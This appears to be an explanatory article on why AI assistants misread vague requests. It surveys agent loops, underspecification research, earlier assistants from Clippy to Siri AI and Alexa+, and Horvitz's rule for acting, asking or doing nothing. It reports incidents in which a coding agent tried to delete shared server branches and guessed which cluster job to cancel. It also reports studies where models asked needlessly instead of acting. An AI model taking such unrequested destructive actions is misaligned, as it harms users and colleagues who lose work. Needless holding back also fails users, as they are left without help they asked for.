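# Reliability of AI assistants given vague instructions and many possible actions

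## From a request to an action: how an assistant works and where it can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools in a loop, reading the result of each call before making the next. These assistants edit files, send messages, order goods and manage servers. People instruct them in ordinary language, often in one short sentence, which seldom specifies everything the agent has to do. The agent decides the rest, and sometimes it picks an action the user did not want, even though the request was honest and all the software worked as intended.

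*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article by Anthropic about its coding agent, gives an example adapted from the company's internal log of agent incidents. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". GitHub's *Branches* describes a branch as a contained area of a software project where a developer can build a feature or fix a bug apart from everyone else's changes. A branch can exist on the developer's own machine, on the team's shared server, or on both. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, but the agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match some of them and issued a command to delete those.

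### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Claude Code works in much the same way.

1. The user types a request.
2. The harness, which is the program around the model, builds a longer text from it, the prompt. It adds standing instructions, a description of each tool, the folders the agent may write to, the rules on when to ask permission, any notes the user keeps for the project, and the name of the current folder.
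3. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is a request that the harness run one action, such as a command or a web search.
4. The harness runs the call, unless a permission rule stops it, and appends the output to the prompt.
5. The model reads the extended prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it. That message ends the turn. It may report on the work or put a question to the user.

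A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, but the user's request appears only once, at the start. In the branch incident, the model first listed the branches, which changed nothing, and then used their names to write the deletion command. The model could have ended its turn with a question before deleting the branches, or the harness could have held the command until the user approved it. Anthropic's developer documentation describes hooks, small programs that block or alter a tool call before it runs, and the company has since built an automated check for commands like this one.

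The rest of the prompt also matters, because the prompt is the model's only information about the task. When a conversation approaches the limit on prompt length, both harnesses replace the earlier part with a shorter version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that this may remove detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

### What the user leaves out

According to the same guide, users need not say which files to read or which commands to run. This is most of the product's appeal, since a user who had to name every branch and command could just type the command. But it leaves many decisions to the agent. The branch request contained a loose verb, a kind of object and an adjective. The agent had to decide whether to work on the user's machine or the server, how old a branch had to be to count as "old", whose branches to include, what to do with unfinished work, and which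 command to run.

Much of this depends on the target, the object that an action is meant to change. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent guessed the target. A user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster of computers. The agent queried the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

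*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) sorts mistakes like these by where they arise. The agent may call the wrong tool, as when a user wants to request $30 from Daniel and the agent sends him money instead. It may call the right tool with values that nothing in the conversation supports. Or the user may say only to "handle" a payment request, and the agent pays it, although rejecting it or asking what to do would have fitted the instruction equally well. Comparing the action with the user's words can expose the first error but not the last, because paying the request doesn't contradict anything the user said.

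She and her colleagues call a request underspecified when the request and the available context together do not settle which actions the user wants. This differs from ambiguity, which is a property of the words. For example, "Invite Sam and Alex's manager" has two meanings in any context. "Delete the old branch" has only one meaning, and it is a complete instruction in a project with a single old branch, but it is underspecified in a project with six. Rereading the request will not show which branch the user means, so the agent has to look for the answer in its surroundings or ask the user.

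*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, under which a request is underspecified if nobody can complete it without the missing information. The wider definition suits the branch case better, because the agent there had a workable interpretation and acted on it. Still, *LHAW* has a useful list of what can be missing. Pu and colleagues drew the list from failures on 33 tasks in a simulated software company, then used it to remove details from tasks that agents could otherwise do. The last column below applies the list to the branches.

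| What is missing | Everyday example | Left open | In "clean up old branches" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: what counts as done | "Write the summary." | For whom? How long? | Delete them, or only list them? |
| Constraint: limits and thresholds | "Book a reasonable flight." | On what budget? | How old is old? |
| Input: which file, source or system | "Use the latest dataset." | Which one, stored where? | The user's machine or the server? |
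| Context: background knowledge | "Send the report to the team." | Which team? By email or chat? | Who still needs which branch? |

### How many actions are open

A gap in the instructions does more harm when the agent has more ways to fill it. An agent's action space is the set of all actions it can take with its tools and credentials. A form with five buttons allows only five actions, so the designer can check each one, add a warning to the dangerous one and leave out any that nobody should press. However badly the software misreads a request, it can only take one of those five actions.

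A shell, the text window in which programmers type commands, offers no such list. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code can do whatever its user could do from the command line. Commands take arguments and combine into programs, so the number of possible actions grows quickly. Git, the program that manages branches, accepts any number of names in one delete command, according to its manual. A project with 20 deletable branches therefore permits 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 different deletions, of which the user wanted at most one. A browser is similarly open-ended, because it reaches every site where the user has an account and every button on those sites.

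Earlier agents had less freedom to act. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, describes a shift from fixed, predefined calls towards code that the model writes itself and direct control of interfaces. According to the survey, the key advantage of predefined calls is that their restricted scope makes them safer.

Developers gave up some of that safety because agents complete more work with the wider interface. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had only a shell with agents that had only a fixed catalog of tools. On 174 tasks in a simulated software company, where the catalog held 60 tools, the shell raised one model's score from 44.9% to 69.4% and another's from 45.3% to 67.1%. On 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, the gain was smaller, between 4.8 and 7.4 percentage points. The shell agents used fewer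 tokens (the units of text a model processes) throughout. The scores measure how much of the assigned work an agent completed and do not count changes it should not have made. The paper recommends the shell only where an operator can isolate what it runs.

### What the user can take back

A wrong guess does little harm if the user can undo the resulting action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's actions into three classes. Some actions, such as listing branches, leave the outside world unchanged. A reversible action has an inverse, and doing the action and then its inverse has the same effect as doing nothing. An irreversible action has no practical remedy.

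Whether an action can be reversed also depends on the circumstances. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports that exact restoration is possible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever acted already has the authority to restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Deleting a public message, for example, does not make its readers forget it. Restoring can also do damage. In the paper's file experiments, restoring a saved copy of a whole file erased whatever another person had added since.

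The safeguards against losing a branch therefore depend heavily on where it is stored. On the user's own machine, Git's ordinary delete command works only if the branch's work is already part of the code the user is on, though a forced version skips this check. If a branch is lost anyway, Tower's *What is git reflog* shows how to find its last state in a local log and recreate it. The safeguards on a shared server are less consistent. The hosting service GitHub hides the delete button on its website while a branch has an open pull request (a proposal to merge its changes into another branch). GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request* also describes a restore button for branches whose pull request has closed. An agent working from a shell bypasses the delete button, and the restore button covers only some of the branches it might delete.

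Anthropic calls the deletion in its example irreversible. That is literally too strong if a colleague still has a copy of the branch, but it is reasonable under the second of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, because the user cannot restore the branch without finding that colleague.

"Blast radius" is the usual term for how far an action's consequences spread and how hard they are to undo. An agent can misjudge it in good faith. Typical errors, according to Anthropic, are mistaking a shared resource for a test copy or someone else's branch for the agent's own.

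### Six readings of one request

Even the word "old" has no agreed meaning. GitHub's *Viewing branches in your repository* defines a stale branch as one to which nobody has added work in three months, and suggests using the list of stale branches to decide what to delete. GitHub also has separate views for the user's own branches, active branches and all branches. Together with the choice between machine and server, these distinctions give the request at least the following readings.

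| Reading | If the user meant something else |
|---|---|
| List the branches that look old and delete nothing | The user has to send one more message |
| Delete branches from the user's machine if their work is already in the main code | Hardly anything is lost |
| Delete every old branch from the user's machine, finished or not | Unfinished work vanishes from view, and the user has to dig it out of Git's log |
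| Delete the user's own old branches from the server | The user may lose a backup, and colleagues who build on those branches lose the shared copy |
| Delete everybody's stale branches from the server | Colleagues lose work they had merely paused, and someone has to hunt for surviving copies |
| Delete whatever on the server matches a pattern of names | As above, and branches in daily use may match the pattern too |

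The agent in Anthropic's example acted on the last of these. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test agents on 69 kinds of routine operation, including deleting stale branches, each based on a documented incident, vulnerability or tool behaviour. They distinguish two kinds of overstep that a record of completed tasks would miss. The agent may act on the wrong target, such as a colleague's branch, or exceed the scope of the task, for instance by forcing a deletion when the ordinary command would have worked.

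Even a program without a language model can do this kind of damage if it misjudges what is "unused". In *Active PR branches automatically deleted*, a discussion on the forum of the compiler project LLVM, a contributor reported that a clean-up bot had deleted all of their branches, apparently more than once. The bot was supposed to delete users' branches that had no pull request. The likely explanation, which another participant thought sounded right, was that a GitHub outage had hidden the pull requests from the bot. The rule left little room for interpretation, but the bot applied it to incomplete information. An agent that looks for evidence of what is "old" runs the same risk, and it may also choose the wrong rule.

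### Reliability and capability

A reliable assistant does what the user wanted, does so every time, and causes only limited damage when it gets something wrong. Capability, by contrast, is whether the assistant can do the task at all. The agent that tried to delete the branches was capable enough to find them, write a pattern and produce the command. A more skilled agent that misread the request in the same way would only have deleted them faster.

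Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts. Consistency means getting the same result on repeated runs. Robustness means coping with rephrased requests and faulty tools. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence tracks its success. Safety, which they define narrowly, means that failures are no more severe than can be tolerated.

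Their measure of consistency shows how far an average success rate can mislead. An agent that completes a task with probability *p* scores (2*p* − 1)² on that task, and its overall score is the average across all tasks. Two agents that each succeed 80% of the time can therefore score very differently. An agent that always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two scores 1, while an agent with an 80% chance on every task scores 0.36. Users of the first agent can learn which two tasks to do themselves, but users of the second have to check everything. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

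Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Safety improved more, with the newest models breaking the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often. The study leaves safety out of its overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look fine on average.

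Each of those benchmark tasks had a right answer that the researchers could check. The right answer to "clean up old branches" depends on what the user had in mind. An agent could pass every consistency test by deleting the same wrong branches each time.

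## Earlier assistants, from the Office paper clip to Siri and Alexa

Software companies tried to work out what users wanted long before they had language models. Microsoft Research began the Lumiere project in 1993 to infer from people's behaviour what help they needed. Parts of it reached the public in Office 97 as the Office Assistant, the animated paper clip that users called Clippy. Siri and Alexa later avoided most of the guesswork by accepting only a limited range of commands. Apple and Amazon have since rebuilt both products around language models so that people can make requests outside that range.

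### Lumiere and the Office Assistant

The Lumiere researchers began by watching experts help people with Microsoft's programs. In some sessions, called "Wizard of Oz" studies, a hidden person played the part of the software. The researchers built the clues the experts relied on into Bayesian networks, which revise the probability of each explanation as new evidence comes in. This evidence came from the user's background, their recent actions and any question they typed (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998, *The Lumiere Project*).

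The prototype estimated how likely the user was to need each kind of help and, separately, how likely they were to welcome an interruption. Suppose someone keeps opening and closing the chart menu in Excel. The software might estimate a 70% chance that they need help with charts but only a 20% chance that they want to be interrupted. It would then offer help only if the user had set the threshold below 20%. In *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz describes how every piece of unrequested advice came with a slider for this threshold, running from "bother me less" to "bother me more". The advice appeared in a small window that did not interrupt typing and closed with a brief apology if the user ignored it. Horvitz later worked out a general rule for when software should act on a guess.

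Office 97 kept only part of this. A user could type a question in their own words, such as how to print sideways, and the probabilistic analysis would find the help topic on landscape pages. The analysis also used the user's recent actions, but it ran only when the user asked for help. The Office team wrote a fairly simple set of rules to decide when the paper clip should appear uninvited. Horvitz writes that the researchers worried when they heard of this plan, because they expected the tips to distract people. They hoped that later versions would use their own method and windows that users didn't have to dismiss.

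Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, gives the product team's side in Hardcore Software's _042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown_. One of the simplest rules did the most damage. If a user started a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed Return, the Assistant offered to help with the letter. Users who accepted had to work through a complicated series of forms, and most of the options went unused. The team had thought this acceptable because Word already showed the same tip in a yellow bar across the top of the screen.

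The two accounts disagree about the cause. Sinofsky says the artificial intelligence was inadequate because Office had too many commands and possible decisions at any moment for the software to guess well. By Sinofsky's account, Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher behind the technology, later told *The Economist* that Office had used too little of it. Nobody can tell from the product who is right, because Microsoft never shipped the researchers' method for timing interruptions. The letter rule, though, supports Horvitz. It usually identified the user's goal correctly, since most people who type "Dear" and a name are writing a letter. But it offered help without estimating whether the user wanted any, which Lumiere did separately.

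The Assistant also shows that wrong guesses can make a product fail even when each one is harmless. It mostly offered advice, so a user could dismiss a bad guess with a click. Microsoft ran more than 25,000 hours of usability studies for Office 97, and Sinofsky recalls frequent praise for the character in early tests. The tests may have missed the problem because a participant saw the offer once or twice, while an office worker saw it with every letter. Microsoft improved the Assistant in the next release and retired it in the one after that.

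### Siri and Alexa: a fixed list of commands

Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon released Alexa with its Echo speaker in 2014. The software matched each user's command to an intent, an action that a developer had defined in advance. Each intent had slots, or blanks for the details the action needed. The table shows how one command goes through this process.

| Stage | Result for "Alexa, set the bedroom lamp to 40 percent" |
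|---|---|
| Speech recognition turns the sound into text | "set the bedroom lamp to forty percent" |
| A classifier picks an intent from the list | Set brightness |
| The software fills the device slot | Bedroom lamp |
| The software fills the level slot | 40 |
| Ordinary program code carries out the intent | The lamp changes to 40% |

If the user leaves out the level, that slot stays empty, and the software asks a question that a developer wrote for that slot. This makes missing details easy to detect. An agent with a shell has no such slots to check, so it can respond to "clean up old branches" by running a deletion command without detecting that anything is missing.

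The design also keeps the number of possible actions small. In a home with 12 lamps and brightness levels from 0 to 100, this intent allows 12 × 101 = 1,212 actions, and the worst of them turns off a light that someone needs.

In return, users have to ask for something on the list. "Make it cosy in here for reading" might call for the same lamp at the same brightness, but it names no device or level, and probably no developer wrote an intent for cosiness. The assistant then either rejects the request or picks the nearest intent. "Turn off everything except the hall light" can fail because the intent may have a slot for a device but none for an exception. Developers can add both cases, but people will always phrase requests in other ways. Apple opened Siri to other companies' apps in 2016, but only for a few kinds of task, such as messages, payments and ride booking. Amazon let outside developers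 define their own intents in add-ons called skills, but users often had to remember the skill's name and a phrase it would accept.

Many people settled on a few commands that worked. mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), a German commentary by a long-time owner of several Echo devices, describes using Alexa for lights, timers, alarms, the shopping list and the radio. Amazon reported similar use in Japan. At a launch event covered in *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), a manager said that Alexa had carried out over 2.6 billion smart-home actions there in a year and played more than 520 million hours of music.

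### Purchases and messages nobody intended

An assistant with few possible actions can still carry out one of them by mistake. In early 2017 a six-year-old in Texas talked to the family's Echo about a dollhouse and cookies, and Amazon delivered both. When a television presenter in San Diego repeated the child's words on air, viewers complained that their devices had tried to order dollhouses. Amazon replied that customers already had to confirm a voice purchase by saying "yes" to Alexa. Customers could also switch off voice purchasing or require a spoken code.

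A case from Portland, Oregon, in 2018 shows how such a confirmation can fail. An Echo recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. Amazon explained it as a series of mishearings:

1. The device woke up at a word that sounded like "Alexa".
2. The software took part of the conversation for a request to send a message.
3. Alexa asked aloud who the message was for, and the software matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list.
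4. Alexa asked whether the name was right, and the software took something else the couple said for "right".

The software filled every slot and asked for confirmation before sending, as its designers intended, but nobody in the room was talking to it. Asking more times would have helped only if someone had noticed. Amazon called the sequence of events unlikely and said it was looking for ways to make it even less likely.

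### Facebook M: an open-ended assistant with human staff

In August 2015 Facebook announced M, an assistant inside its Messenger app that accepted written requests for almost anything. Business Insider's *Facebook is killing off M, the messenger assistant that books dinner reservations* gives gift ideas and restaurant bookings as examples. Software handled part of the work, and employees called trainers handled the rest. Unlike with Siri or Alexa, a person could therefore read a vague request and work out what it meant.

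That made M expensive. At the start, it had a few dozen trainers for a few hundred users, while Messenger had 700 million users, according to Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders*. Even at one trainer for every hundred users, Facebook would have needed seven million trainers to offer M to all of them. M reached only about 2,000 people in California, according to ITPro's *Facebook bins M, its AI-powered virtual assistant*, which says it was popular with them.

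Facebook closed M on 19 January 2018, saying it had started the project to learn what people expected of an assistant. PYMNTS's *Facebook's M Assistant Says Goodbye* reports that the company kept a set of suggestions that were fully automated and covered only a short list of actions: making payments, planning outings and sending stickers.

### The Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1

By 2024 language models could interpret a vague request without a human trainer, and two start-ups sold devices that relied on this ability. Humane's AI Pin, which cost $699 plus $24 a month, clipped to the wearer's clothes and could project text onto their palm. It had no apps. The wearer said what they wanted, and the software was supposed to find the right service. Reviewers found the Pin slow, often wrong and prone to overheating, and at launch it could not set a timer. The gadget reviewer Marques Brownlee called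 it the worst product he had ever reviewed. By that summer customers were returning Pins faster than Humane sold them. HP bought most of the company's assets for $116 million in February 2025, and the Pins stopped working at the end of that month.

Rabbit said that the "large action model" behind the R1, its $199 handheld device, would learn to operate other companies' apps as a person does, which would in principle let it use every button in every app. At launch the R1 connected to four services: Spotify, Uber, DoorDash and the image generator Midjourney. Reviewers had trouble getting even these to work and complained about the battery. Rabbit survived, and it added a feature for operating websites later in 2024 and released an overhaul of the R1's software in September 2025.

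These reviews describe a few people's experience over some days and do not give success rates. Still, both companies had promised more than a phone assistant could do, but their devices could at first do less than the buyer's phone.

### Apple's second attempt at Siri

In June 2024 Apple announced a more personal Siri that was supposed to draw on the user's own messages, files and calendar, and to carry out actions inside apps. The company postponed it in March 2025. Willison (2025), in *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, quotes a Bloomberg report on an internal meeting where Robby Walker, then in charge of Siri, said the delay was because the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. At those rates, someone who made five requests a day would see one or two fail.

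Apple's executives later gave much the same explanation in public. The Verge's *Craig Federighi confirms Apple's first attempt at an AI Siri wasn't good* (2025) reports that Federighi, Apple's head of software, said the company had wanted the new Siri to be "really, really reliable" and had not managed it in time. According to Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025), Apple had two designs in progress. It built its 2024 demonstrations on the first, spent months improving it, and concluded that more work would not bring it up to standard. eWeek's *Apple Delays Siri Upgrade to Spring 2026* cites a more specific account from Bloomberg, in which older software handled basic tasks, a newer platform handled the advanced features, and joining them caused bugs.

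A year later Mike Rockwell, who had taken over Siri, described the abandoned version more favourably. In 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, he says it added tool calling to the original Siri and that Apple "had it working", but that it fell short of what the company wanted. The two explanations are compatible, since software that succeeds four times in five can work in a demonstration and still fail often enough to annoy people who use it every day.

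The rebuilt product, Siri AI, was released to the public on 14 September 2026. Apple trained it partly with Google's Gemini models, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). It was still labelled a beta and was available only in English at first, with five more languages due in October, according to Gizmodo's *Here's When You Can Finally Download iOS 27 and Siri AI*. iPhone and iPad owners in the European Union did not get it with that release. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the EU's Digital Markets Act, under which regulators had rejected its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely.

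Apple has been extending Siri AI since then. In early November it released a test version that lets developers begin connecting their apps to Siri AI, according to *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* (Hardy, 2026). *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the next test version gave Siri access to health data and the full text of web pages, and set daily limits on using AI features.

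Reports of how well Siri AI works differ widely. The fullest critical account, MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, covers a month with the pre-release version in the summer of 2026. The reviewer found it much better than the old Siri at ordinary commands, including requests to set several timers in one sentence, but erratic at actions inside apps. Siri AI returned an empty list when asked for the notes in a certain folder, and said a note contained no links when it contained one. It cut short a list of overdue reminders, apologised when the reviewer objected, and then did the same again. It also asked the reviewer to confirm that it should copy a screenshot, then said it could not copy screenshots.

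Answers drawn from the user's personal information never worked for this reviewer. Yet Cult of Mac (2026) tested the same feature in the first pre-release version, using questions about the tester's own data, and found that it did as well as in Apple's examples in nearly every test. The blog post *The New Siri AI*, from the same summer, calls Siri "reliably intelligent" despite bugs. These reports each come from a single user, with different phones, data and questions, so none of them can establish a general success rate. Because they disagree, a buyer could not have told from any one of them whether the feature would work on their own phone.

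MacStories reviewer Viticci had warmed to Siri AI by the time of its release. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) rates the underlying models well below those of competitors but values the assistant's access to the phone, its apps and the owner's information, which no rival can match.

### Alexa+ and the lamp

Amazon faced a harder version of the same problem, because millions of households already relied on the old Alexa to turn on the lights. It showed a version with a language model in September 2023 but did not announce Alexa+ until February 2025. A month earlier, Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's work on general AI, told the *Financial Times* that invented answers had to be "close to zero" and that Alexa had to act quickly and reliably across a very large number of connected services.

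Alexa+ is now a mass-market product. In the United States, it comes free with Amazon Prime (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*), and people can use it on speakers, tablets, phones and the web. Amazon opened it to early users in Japan at the end of October 2026.

The German reviewer at mobiFlip gave up on Alexa+ after a week. Simple lighting commands felt slow, and Alexa+ confused rooms, groups and devices or failed to recognise them. In one case the reviewer named a lamp and a brightness, and Alexa+ tried to turn up the heating. A fixed "set brightness" intent cannot change the heating, although the old software could in principle have picked the wrong intent. The reviewer went back to the old Alexa and preferred being told that it could not help to having an easy command confidently misread. This is one household's experience of an early version,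 but the failure is serious for Amazon because it affects the commands people bought the speaker for.

### Range and dependability

The history suggests a trade-off. Narrow assistants were usually dependable, but people used them for little beyond a few tasks, while open-ended assistants were usually not dependable.

The Portland recording and the paper clip's offers to help with letters both came from narrow assistants. A short list of actions limits how much damage a mistake can do, but the software can still act at the wrong moment or on words that nobody addressed to it. Narrow assistants can also be widely used. Amazon counts more than 400 million users in a year for Alexa for Shopping, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026). That assistant handles a single activity, in a shop whose catalogue and checkout Amazon controls.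 The figure does not show how often the assistant did what the customer wanted.

Among the open-ended assistants, M may have been dependable, but only because people did much of the work, and Facebook published no error rate. Siri AI is the better counterexample. It accepts almost any request, and at least some users found that it nearly always worked. But only the requests are open-ended. To act inside an app, Siri AI still depends on App Intents, Apple's system for developers to define in advance the actions an assistant can take. A language model has replaced the old classifier for interpreting vague requests, but the list of actions remains. Most of the failures that MacStories described were missing results and refusals, which did not change the reviewer's notes or reminders.

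## When to act, when to ask and when to do nothing

An assistant that is unsure what the user wants can act, ask a question or do nothing. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) sets out a general rule for choosing. The assistant weighs the probability that it has guessed the user's goal correctly against how bad it would be to guess wrong, miss a chance to help or ask a needless question.

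### LookOut

Horvitz illustrated the rule with LookOut, an add-on for Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or schedule an appointment. The estimate came from a text classifier that Horvitz first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut then kept learning from what the user did next.

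LookOut opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment when it calculated a high probability that the user wanted help with scheduling. When the probability was moderate, it asked first. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud and listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away". If nobody answered, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. When the probability was low, LookOut did nothing, though the user could still start it by clicking an icon.

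A wrong guess here usually did nothing worse than open an unwanted window, because the user had to save the draft before it became an appointment.

### The threshold for acting

The rule starts from four possible outcomes.

| | The user has the goal | The user does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant acts | The user is spared some work | The user has to deal with an unwanted result |
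| The assistant does nothing | The user does the work by hand | Nothing changes |

Horvitz gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and picks the option with the higher expected value, which is the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Only two differences affect the choice. Let *a* be the gain from acting, compared with doing nothing, when the user has the goal. Let *b* be the loss from acting, compared with doing nothing, when they do not. If the user has the goal with probability *p*, then acting is worth, on average,

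*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*

more than doing nothing. This is positive when

*p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*).

If the gain from a right guess equals the loss from a wrong one, the assistant should act whenever its guess is more likely right than wrong. If the loss is nine times the gain, the assistant needs to be more than 90% sure.

The threshold also depends on the user's circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted window bothers users more when they are concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold, and less when they have a large screen, which lowers it. A user in a hurry loses more when wanted help doesn't appear, which also lowers the threshold.

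### The option to ask

A needless question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but a question before a wanted action wastes some of the user's time. Horvitz therefore sets two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting.

They are easy to calculate if every question inconveniences the user by the same amount *c*, the user always answers correctly, and the assistant acts only after a "yes". Asking is then worth *pa* − *c*, because every question inconveniences the user, but the user benefits only if they have the goal.

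- Asking beats doing nothing when *pa* − *c* > 0, so when *p* > *c*/*a*.
- Asking beats acting when *pa* − *c* > *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*, so when *p* < 1 − *c*/*b*.

The gain *a* drops out of the second condition because the user gets it either way. With asking, the user loses *c* each time but avoids an occasional loss of *b*. If *c* is more than *ab*/(*a* + *b*), the two conditions cannot both hold, so asking is never the best choice.

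### The branch example in numbers

Suppose an agent is asked to "clean up old branches" and has picked out a set to delete. Deleting them would save the user five minutes if that is what the user meant, and a question would take one minute to answer. Undoing a wrong deletion on the user's own machine might also take five minutes. On the shared server, colleagues might need 5,000 minutes, or about two working weeks, to find or redo what they lost. These figures are invented, but the gap between five minutes and 5,000 is realistic.

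| | User's machine (*b* = 5) | Shared server (*b* = 5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent cannot ask, it should act when *p* is above | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| If it can ask, asking is best when *p* is between | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.9998 |
| Average value of acting at *p* = 0.9 | 4 minutes gained | 495.5 minutes lost |
| Average value of asking at *p* = 0.9 | 3.5 minutes gained | 3.5 minutes gained |

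An agent that is 90% sure the user wants some branches deleted should delete the ones on the user's machine but ask about the ones on the server, because that much confidence justifies a reversible action but not an irreversible one. If a developer requires the same confidence for every action, the agent will either pester users about trivial changes or make dangerous ones without asking.

### Requests with many readings

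LookOut had to guess about only one goal. When an instruction has several possible readings, an agent could estimate the probability of each and how good every available action would be under it. It should then calculate the average value, weighted by those probabilities, of learning the right reading and taking the best action for it, and subtract the average value of the best single action it could choose now. The difference is the most a question can be worth. If one action is best under every reading, the difference is zero, and even a quick question wastes the user's time.

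*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from this last case and tests whether language models can recognise it. Under its rule, a model should act if at least one action is acceptable under every admissible reading of the instruction. If each reading allows an acceptable action but no single action is acceptable under all of them, the model should ask a question that distinguishes the readings. If no action meets the user's requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

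In one example, four people have each ranked four apartments and want the one whose lowest ranking is as high as possible.

- The model does not know whether the first person prefers apartment 3 or apartment 1. Apartment 1 wins in either case, so the model should choose it.
- The model does not know whether the same person prefers apartment 1 or apartment 2. Whichever they prefer wins, so the model should ask.
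- The group sets a maximum rent of 7,000 and a maximum commute of 18 minutes, and no apartment meets both limits. Asking about preferences cannot help. The model should suggest raising the rent limit to 10,000 or the commute limit to 52 minutes.

The main evaluation used 4,320 prompts about apartments, meetings, sharing out objects, and matching two groups of people. The two prompts in each pair had the same kind of uncertainty, but only one called for a question or a changed requirement. A program calculated the right answers. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6-Astra, Claude-5-Sonnet, Gemini-3.1-Pro and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B.

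GPT-6-Astra chose the right kind of response for 92.57% of prompts, and got both prompts right in 85.56% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on prompts where it should simply have acted. It got 14% of those prompts wrong, compared with less than 1% of the others. Claude-5-Sonnet showed the same weakness, making 468 of its 551 errors on prompts where it should have acted. Both models nearly always held back when they needed to, but they also held back when the missing information made no difference.

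The test prompts listed asking as an available response and gave every relevant fact, including which preference or objective was in doubt. A user who types "clean up old branches" gives no such hints, which may explain why the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server without asking.

The wording of the prompts also mattered. On 2,160 tasks, Li and colleagues compared the original prompts with two more explicit versions. One specified exactly what an answer had to contain, and the other also required supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. The table shows how often each model chose the right kind of response.

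| Prompt | GPT-6-Astra | Claude-5-Sonnet | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.59% | 85.74% | 92.08% |
| Contents of the answer specified | 94.58% | 90.56% | 95.79% |
| Contents specified and evidence required | 97.59% | 94.21% | 96.99% |

Requiring evidence makes a model compare the readings before it decides. A developer could put this requirement in an agent's standing instructions. A reminder about when to step in helped only slightly once the prompt specified what the answer should contain.

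The study also reports a much lower score for fully correct responses, which was 50.79% for GPT-6-Astra with the original prompts. This score is a poor measure of the model's judgement, because all 720 of its proposals to change a requirement failed the check for leaving the resulting action out of the expected field. The original prompts had not always made clear where the action belonged. When the prompts specified what the field should contain, the score rose to 94.40%.

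Li and colleagues' rule is stricter than Horvitz's because it ignores both how likely each reading is and how bad the consequences would be. A reading with a 1% chance of being right counts as much as one with a 90% chance, so the two rules agree only if asking has no drawbacks. No single deletion is right under every reading of the branch request, so an agent following the stricter rule would always ask. Always asking makes sense on the server but is overcautious on the user's own machine. The benchmark also specifies in advance which readings are admissible, whereas an agent would have to decide this for itself.

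### Doing less, but doing it correctly

Horvitz also recommends dealing with doubt by doing a smaller part of the job and getting it right. When LookOut could not tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the user to pick the day. Even when it guessed the wrong week, the user was usually close to the right one.

The agent could list the old branches, with the owner of each and the date of its last change. Suppose this saves the user three minutes whichever reading of the instruction is correct, and the other figures stay the same. If the branches are on the user's machine, listing them is best until the probability that the user wants them deleted reaches 0.8, and deleting them is best above that. Asking a bare question is no longer the best choice at any probability. If the branches are on the server, listing them is best up to 0.8, asking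 is best from 0.8 to 0.9998, and deleting them is best only above 0.9998.

A list also makes a later question easier to answer. A user who sees the branch names may notice that one belongs to a colleague, which they might not have thought of if the agent had only asked, "Should I delete the old branches?"

But a small step has to be useful in itself. If the user wanted the branches deleted and has no interest in checking them, listing them first achieves no more than asking would, and it takes longer.

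### Where the numbers come from

LookOut's classifier produced a probability for every message, but an agent's tool call doesn't come with one. A developer can ask the agent for its confidence, but then has to check whether the answer is calibrated, meaning that the agent is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

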